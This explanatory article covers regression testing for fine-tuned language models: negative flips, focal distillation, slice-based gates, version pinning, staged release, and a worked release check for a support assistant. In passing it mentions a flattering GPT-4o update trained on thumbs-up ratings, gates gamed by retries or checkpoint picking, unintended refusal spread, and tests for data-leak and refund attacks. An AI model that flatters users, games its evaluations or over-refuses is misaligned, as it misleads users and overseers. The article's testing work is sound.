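If that restriction had spread to other research tasks, it would be an unintended side effect of a deliberate change. The complaints don't show that it spread, because users may be noticing the intended restriction, ordinary mistakes or a general increase in caution. Anthropic could test for this by giving the model the same non-kernel research tasks immediately before and after the training that imposed the restriction.

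## Do regression-testing practices from software transfer?

Repeating the same tasks before and after a change is routine in ordinary software and is called regression testing. Suppose an online shop's program sometimes applies a discount twice. A programmer fixes the mistake and adds a test to check that a £100 order with a 10% discount comes to exactly £90. From then on, a computer reruns this test and thousands of others whenever anyone changes the program. If the total comes out at £81, the change has broken something that used to work, and it isn't accepted until someone fixes the problem.

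Regression testing in software relies on three assumptions: a test gives the same result every time unless the program has changed, someone knows the correct result, and developers can trace which tests a change could affect. They can trace this because tools can record which lines of code each test runs. If a test never runs the shipping calculator, a change to the calculator can't break that test, so nobody needs to rerun it.

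### Which assumptions hold for model weights?

Of the properties that software regression testing relies on, repeatability is the easiest to do without. A model's answers vary between runs, but repeated sampling and paired tests can separate most of that variation from a real change.

Defining a correct output is a bigger problem, since a task such as writing a letter to a friend has countless good answers. Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, describe regression testing of a chatbot as checking that it returns the same answer after a change of model. They question whether the usual tools suit this, because a language model's answer to the same prompt varies. A test suite can still check properties that any good answer must have, such as the right language or a required closing line. Even then, a single failure means little. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based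 Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that correct behaviour in machine learning is often statistical. The result of a test is then a pass rate, and someone has to set the minimum acceptable rate.

Tracing dependencies barely helps in choosing which tests to rerun after fine-tuning, because all prompts share the same weights. A tool that traced which tests depend on the change would list the whole suite. The table shows how this affects eight common practices.

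| Practice | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a frozen suite of tests | Yes | The reference model can answer the same prompts at any time |
| Comparing exact outputs | Not for free text | Many different answers are correct; it still works for labels and numbers |
| Adding a test after each failure | With changes | One prompt shows little, so each failure needs a group of variants |
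| Running only the affected tests | No | Any update can affect any answer |
| Bisecting to find the guilty change | Rarely | Each trial may need a new training run, and causes can combine |
| Pinning a version | Yes, for a company's own weights | A provider can change or retire a hosted model |
| Releasing in stages | With changes | Users may not notice drift, or may like it |
| Blocking releases that fail a gate | With changes | Limits have to apply to pass rates and allow for chance |

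### Why cases break while the average holds

A software team treats every newly failing test as a fault. For models, that rule would block nearly every update. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied the problem in image recognition. They call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and the opposite a positive flip. If $N$ and $P$ are the shares of all cases that flip each way, then

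$$\text{new accuracy}=\text{old accuracy}-N+P,$$

so accuracy shows only the difference between the two.

A model update can break and fix many answers even when overall accuracy barely changes. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA adapters for the same task on Llama 1 and Llama 2. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, rose only from 72.74% to 72.91% between the two versions. But 10.27% of the questions went from right to wrong, so 10.44% must have gone from wrong to right.

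Some of these negative flips are lucky guesses by Llama 1 that Llama 2 didn't repeat. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many from the error rates. A model guessing among four options is wrong three times for every time it is right, so if 27.3% of Llama 1's answers were wrong, about 9.1% were lucky. Llama 2 would miss 27.1% of those, or about 2.5% of all questions. Guessing could therefore explain roughly a quarter of the negative flips.

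Individual test cases can also break when overall accuracy has not fallen. Yan and colleagues compared two image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. Fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights, which should keep the two models closer, but a model can still lose some correct answers while gaining others within a single run. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked a Qwen model through reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of previously solved problems it got wrong kept rising.

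### Training that avoids new errors

One response is to make the new model keep the old one's correct answers. Distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs, does this crudely, because the new model copies the old one's mistakes too. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation gives more weight to the cases that the old model got right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i(\alpha+\beta c_i)\,D\big(\phi_{\text{new}}(x_i),\phi_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big).$$

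Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $D$ is the distance between the two models' outputs for image $x_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. The constants $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the loss penalizes $D$. When the researchers retrained a network in the ordinary way, 6.44% of images flipped from right to wrong. With focal distillation, 2.35% flipped, and the overall error rate rose by less than 0.2 percentage points.

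Echterhoff and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They copy the new model's ordinary adapter and train the copy further, to match the new model wherever the copy predicts the correct next token and the old model everywhere else. In the Llama example, negative flips fell from 10.3% to 6.1% and accuracy rose to 79.5%. The researchers suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from the two models, though the additional training may also have helped. The method achieved little when the new model was already much better than the old one. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, for example, negative flips on HellaSwag rose from 3.1% to 3.3%.

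Later methods rely less on retraining. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes earlier work that averages the weights of the old and new models, which reduces negative flips and keeps much of the improvement. With LoRA, a developer can do this by scaling down the added term $\gamma BA$. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) starts from a fine-tuned model that needs to learn when not to answer. Its method either keeps each answer or replaces it with an abstention, and sets the threshold for abstaining by how many correct answers would be lost. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, keep both models running and send requests that look risky to the old one.

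All these experiments measured flips on the task the researchers were training or updating the model for, so they don't show whether a model still writes in lowercase when asked. InstructReplay comes closer, because it replays prompts from outside the target task. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method could pass on the old model's biases, much as reused answers spread OpenAI's goblins.

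### Judging groups of related cases

The other response is to accept that some cases will break and check where they are. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argue in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that a regression test should cover a slice, a group of related cases, and fail only when the slice's score drops by more than a set amount. A single case is too unstable to be a test, and a developer can't tell what to repair from an average over the whole suite.

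One study tested five versions of GPT-3.5 on labelling online comments as toxic or harmless. It treated every pair of versions as a possible update and tried four prompts on two datasets. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of these comparisons, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the comparisons where accuracy rose, at least one prediction still went from right to wrong, though this is unsurprising with datasets of 174 and 1,000 comments.

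Toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the dataset from the programming site GitHub, but 90% of the negative flips. The newer versions may simply have called fewer discussions toxic. Severe cases made up 54.1% of the toxic discussions and 66.7% of those with negative flips, but there were only 74 toxic discussions in all, so that difference could be chance.

The study also shows why a test has to cover the weights and the prompt together. One GPT-3.5 update lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with a short instruction but raised it by 4.1 points when the prompt also contained two examples.

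Ma and colleagues used the dataset's existing labels, whereas *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) forms slices automatically. The study used an AI agent's attempts to repair 500 real software faults. CASPER uses logs from the agent's old version to compute ten measures of how it worked on each fault, such as how much of its effort went into testing. It then searches for a way to divide the faults into slices of about 5 to 19, so that within each slice the agent behaved similarly and either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

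The share of faults repaired rose from 56.4% to 63.4% when Kimi K2 replaced Devstral Small as the agent's model, but 13 of the 52 slices got worse. A prompt change raised the rate from 37.8% to 62.4%, but made 12 of 60 slices worse.

These counts probably overstate the damage. Muse and colleagues call a slice regressed if its failure rate rises at all, so one unlucky run is enough in a slice of five. The search also picks out slices that the old version passed completely, and their results can only stay the same or get worse. Rerunning the old version would probably produce a few "regressed" slices too. The slices are based on how the agent worked, so they may not correspond to anything a developer would recognise, such as faults in date handling. CASPER has been tried on changes of model and prompt, but it would need a separate test on fine-tuning.

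### Better on average, worse at Python

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compares old and new versions of models that write code, including fine-tuned versions. Each model writes ten Python programs for every task. The tool runs the programs to see whether they work, uses standard software tools to look for faults such as syntax errors and duplicated code, and times the programs when both models' solutions are correct. These checks can be used even when the two models write different programs.

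The researchers downloaded versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder that their makers had fine-tuned on exercises in another programming language, Kotlin. They also tested merged versions, which combine the weights of several models without further training. The table gives the change in percentage points, with negative numbers for worse results. HumanEval+ has 164 short puzzles, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 more practical tasks.

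| Update | Test set | Correct programs | Absence of syntax errors | Absence of duplicated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama fine-tuned on Kotlin | HumanEval+ | +2.0 | −12.9 | +2.1 |
| | BigCodeBench | +3.4 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder fine-tuned on Kotlin | HumanEval+ | +14.9 | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| | BigCodeBench | +9.3 | −3.4 | +1.5 |
| CodeLlama merged with Llama 2 | HumanEval+ | −18.7 | −9.0 | −2.9 |
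| | BigCodeBench | +6.7 | −30.8 | −20.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder merged with two coding models | HumanEval+ | +26.0 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| | BigCodeBench | +2.0 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

Both fine-tuned models solved more Python tasks than before but also made more Python syntax errors, presumably because Kotlin's rules interfered. A gate based only on correct programs would have passed all four fine-tuning results. It would also have passed the merged CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, despite a 31-point increase in syntax errors.

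The study tested only one fine-tuned version of each model, so the figures don't show how much another training run would differ. It does show the value of recording several properties of the same answers, which takes little extra work once the answers exist. Speed is another property worth recording. GPT-4o-mini solved slightly more of the HumanEval+ puzzles than GPT-4o, but its correct programs ran slower on 80% of them.

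### Can a team run fewer tests?

Running a whole suite after every training run takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which cases are likely to break. Testing only the cases where the model is unsure would miss many regressions. Ma and colleagues found that in 63.8% of negative flips, the model had given the same answer 20 times out of 20.

Sheng and Lu tested other warning signs on open models with seven to nine billion weights. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple arithmetic. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differed helped more often. No sign was best in every case, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. Computing these signs also requires the new model to process each prompt, so using them saves little work besides grading.

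CASPER runs one to four cases from each slice on the new version, then ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. Its order was 8% to 49% better than a random one on a measure of how early the regressed slices appear in the list. The smallest gain came from running one case per slice after the change from Devstral to Kimi. Four cases from each of 52 slices is 208 of the 500, so the better rankings don't save very many runs. For a fine-tuned model, it is safer to use such a ranking to decide what to run first and still run everything before release.

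### Finding the cause, pinning and staging

When a software test fails, programmers can often find the change that caused the failure by bisecting. They test the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, discard the half of the changes that can't contain the fault, and repeat. Ten tests are enough to search 1,000 changes this way.

A team with 32 checkpoints saved from a training run can use binary search to find the first faulty one in five tests, provided that the fault persists once it appears. It may not, since some studies found that old facts or refusals disappeared and then partly came back. The search would also show only when the behaviour changed. It may not identify the cause, because the batches around that point usually contain a random mixture of the training data, and the cause may have built up since the start of training.

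Bisecting the data itself means training a new model on half of it, then on a quarter, and so on. Differences between random seeds can hide the effect at every step. The method also depends on the change having a single cause. In OpenAI's early assessment, the flattering GPT-4o update resulted from several changes that had each looked beneficial, and testing halves separately could miss them all. It is usually more realistic to retrain without one suspected ingredient, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.8.

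Pinning a version is simpler. A company that holds its own weights can keep the file forever and check that nobody has altered it. It should also keep the chat template, system prompt and serving software, since changing any of them can change the answers. Customers of a hosted model have less control. By late 2023, OpenAI had twice changed the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo", and its plans for 2024 included retiring four of the five versions that Ma and colleagues had tested. Service can also vary under a fixed name. In August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

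Staged release gives a new version to a few users first. It works well for catching crashes, because they are easy to count. It works less well for catching flattery, because users may rate a more flattering model higher, as they did with GPT-4o. A safer first stage is to run the new model on live requests without showing anyone its replies, then compare them with the current model's replies. This works for only one reply at a time, because the user's next message depends on the reply they saw.

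### Contracts and gates

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) combine several of these practices. Their method is meant for companies whose provider may update a model without notice, but it also suits a company's own fine-tuning. The company writes a contract that states what the model must do, with a numerical target for each requirement, then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A gate checks each group's results against the contract and holds the update for review if any group falls short. For a programming assistant, they suggest a pass rate above 95% on database code, 100% valid formatting and no security violations.

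The researchers tried this with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times by hand. Database and login code stayed fairly stable, while tasks with structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. The trial shows that results can change for one group of tasks while staying stable for another, but it is too small to show how often a gate would be right. A function by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a hidden update, though ordinary sampling could easily explain the change.

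Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. A 100% requirement is a particular problem because a model that gets the format right 99.5% of the time will pass 200 tests in a row only 37% of the time. The gate would usually block such a model even if it hadn't changed.

Some failures deserve an absolute limit. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) separates failures that have a price, such as a mistaken refund, from those that don't, such as revealing a customer's private data. A company can weigh the first kind against the benefits of an update, but it sets a maximum probability for the second kind, and no improvement elsewhere can make up for exceeding it. The paper also recommends withholding some powers from the model. For instance, a support assistant may draft a message about a refund, but a separate check has to approve the payment.

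A gate that only compares each release with the previous one can also miss a gradual decline. If each update may lose up to three points, ten updates can lose thirty without failing once. The contract therefore also needs a fixed minimum score or a reference model that stays the same across releases.

### When the gate becomes a target

A team that has to pass the same gate before every release will gradually start training for it, even without meaning to cheat. If the team picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints, and each score has an independent random error of 1.3 points, the winning score will be about two points too high on average. Retrying has a similar effect. A bad model with a 10% chance of passing each run has a 41% chance of passing if the team runs the gate five times and keeps the best result.

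Repairing a failure can also make a test less informative. The natural fix is to add examples similar to the failed case to the training data. Correcting the discount rule in the shop program corrects it for every order, but a model may learn only the cases that resemble the new examples. For instance, training on IFEval's constraints helped one model much more on IFEval than on IFBench. The test would then pass again but be a poor guide to how the model handles other cases.

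Teams usually keep some test cases private and replace them regularly. People who choose the training data never see these cases and learn only whether the model passed. Replacing the cases doesn't prevent comparison, as it would in many fields, because the reference model can answer the new ones too. A team can also draw fresh requests from the logs after the training data is complete, so that nobody could have trained on them. A random sample contains few rare requests, however, so the team still needs a fixed set for those.

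Neither remedy helps when the model is trained to score well on the measure itself, as GPT-4o was with thumbs-up ratings. At least one part of the gate should use a kind of judgement not used in training, such as that of experienced testers who read the replies and can stop a release.

### A release check for a support assistant

A hypothetical company sells kitchen appliances in Britain, Germany, France and Spain. It fine-tunes an open model with LoRA on 6,000 English answers about its new warranty. Under the system prompt, the assistant must reply in the customer's language and end with a case number, which another program reads.

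Before training starts, the company writes down its tests, limits and what it will do if the model fails. Zhou's list of risks is a useful guide to what to include: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, bias, instability after updates, and deliberate misuse. The company adds tests of default behaviour because *CapTrack* (2026), which studied training on legal and medical material, found that defaults were among the behaviours that changed most. In the table, "loss under 3 points" means the whole 90% interval for the loss must lie below 3 points.

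| Test | Cases | Condition for release | Action after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New warranty questions | 500 | Accuracy at least 5 points higher | Drop the update, which brings too little benefit |
| Attempts to get an unapproved refund or another customer's data | 3,000 | No successes | Block the release and repair the checks around the model before retraining |
| Case number on the last line | 1,000 | Loss under 1 point | Let a program move a misplaced number; retrain if it is missing |
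| Reply in the customer's language | 400 per language | Loss under 3 points in each | Retrain with the reference model's own answers in that language |
| IFEval | 541 | Loss under 5 points | Retrain with replay or a lower learning rate |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 400 per language | Refusals up by less than 3 points in each | Add good answers to such requests and retrain |
| Harmful requests | 400 per language | Compliance up by less than 3 points in each | Block the release, add refusals and retrain |
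| The same complaint under different customers' names | 300 pairs | Unequal offers up by less than 3 points | Block the release and examine the training answers |
| Length and layout of ordinary replies | 1,000 | Median length within 25% of the old one | Support staff compare 50 pairs and decide |
| Open comparison of replies by an LLM | 1,000 | None | A person reads each confirmed difference and turns the important ones into tests |

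Suppose the first candidate passes everything except the language test, which gives these results.

| Language | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss (points) | Upper end of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| German | 12 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| French | 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spanish | 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| All | 21 | 12 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The overall result is well within the limit, but the German one isn't. The team reads the 12 German failures and finds that the assistant answers very short questions in English. The team then adds the reference model's answers to German requests to the training data and trains again.

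The team must run every test on the new candidate, including those the first candidate passed, because the second training run has changed the answers to everything else too. For German, the team also uses 400 new requests, since it chose the remedy after reading the old ones. It keeps the 12 failures and writes variants of each to form a permanent test set of short German questions.

A few of these cases may matter enough to watch individually. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether one patient has really changed. The method divides the change in a case's pass rate by the standard error of that change and counts the change as real if the result exceeds 1.96. If the old model answers a question correctly 18 times out of 20 and the new one 10 times, the result is about 3.1. The method needs more than one answer from each model.

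Once the candidate has passed, it answers live requests for a few days without customers seeing its answers. Then the company gives it to some of its customers and tracks how many ask for a human agent. Suppose 8% normally do, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. With 5,000 conversations a day, this takes about 18 days if the new model handles 2% of them and about two days if it handles 20%. A very small first stage is therefore useful for catching severe failures but poorly suited to detecting small changes.

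The old adapter stays loaded throughout. Both adapters use the same base model and take up little space, so the company can switch back within minutes.
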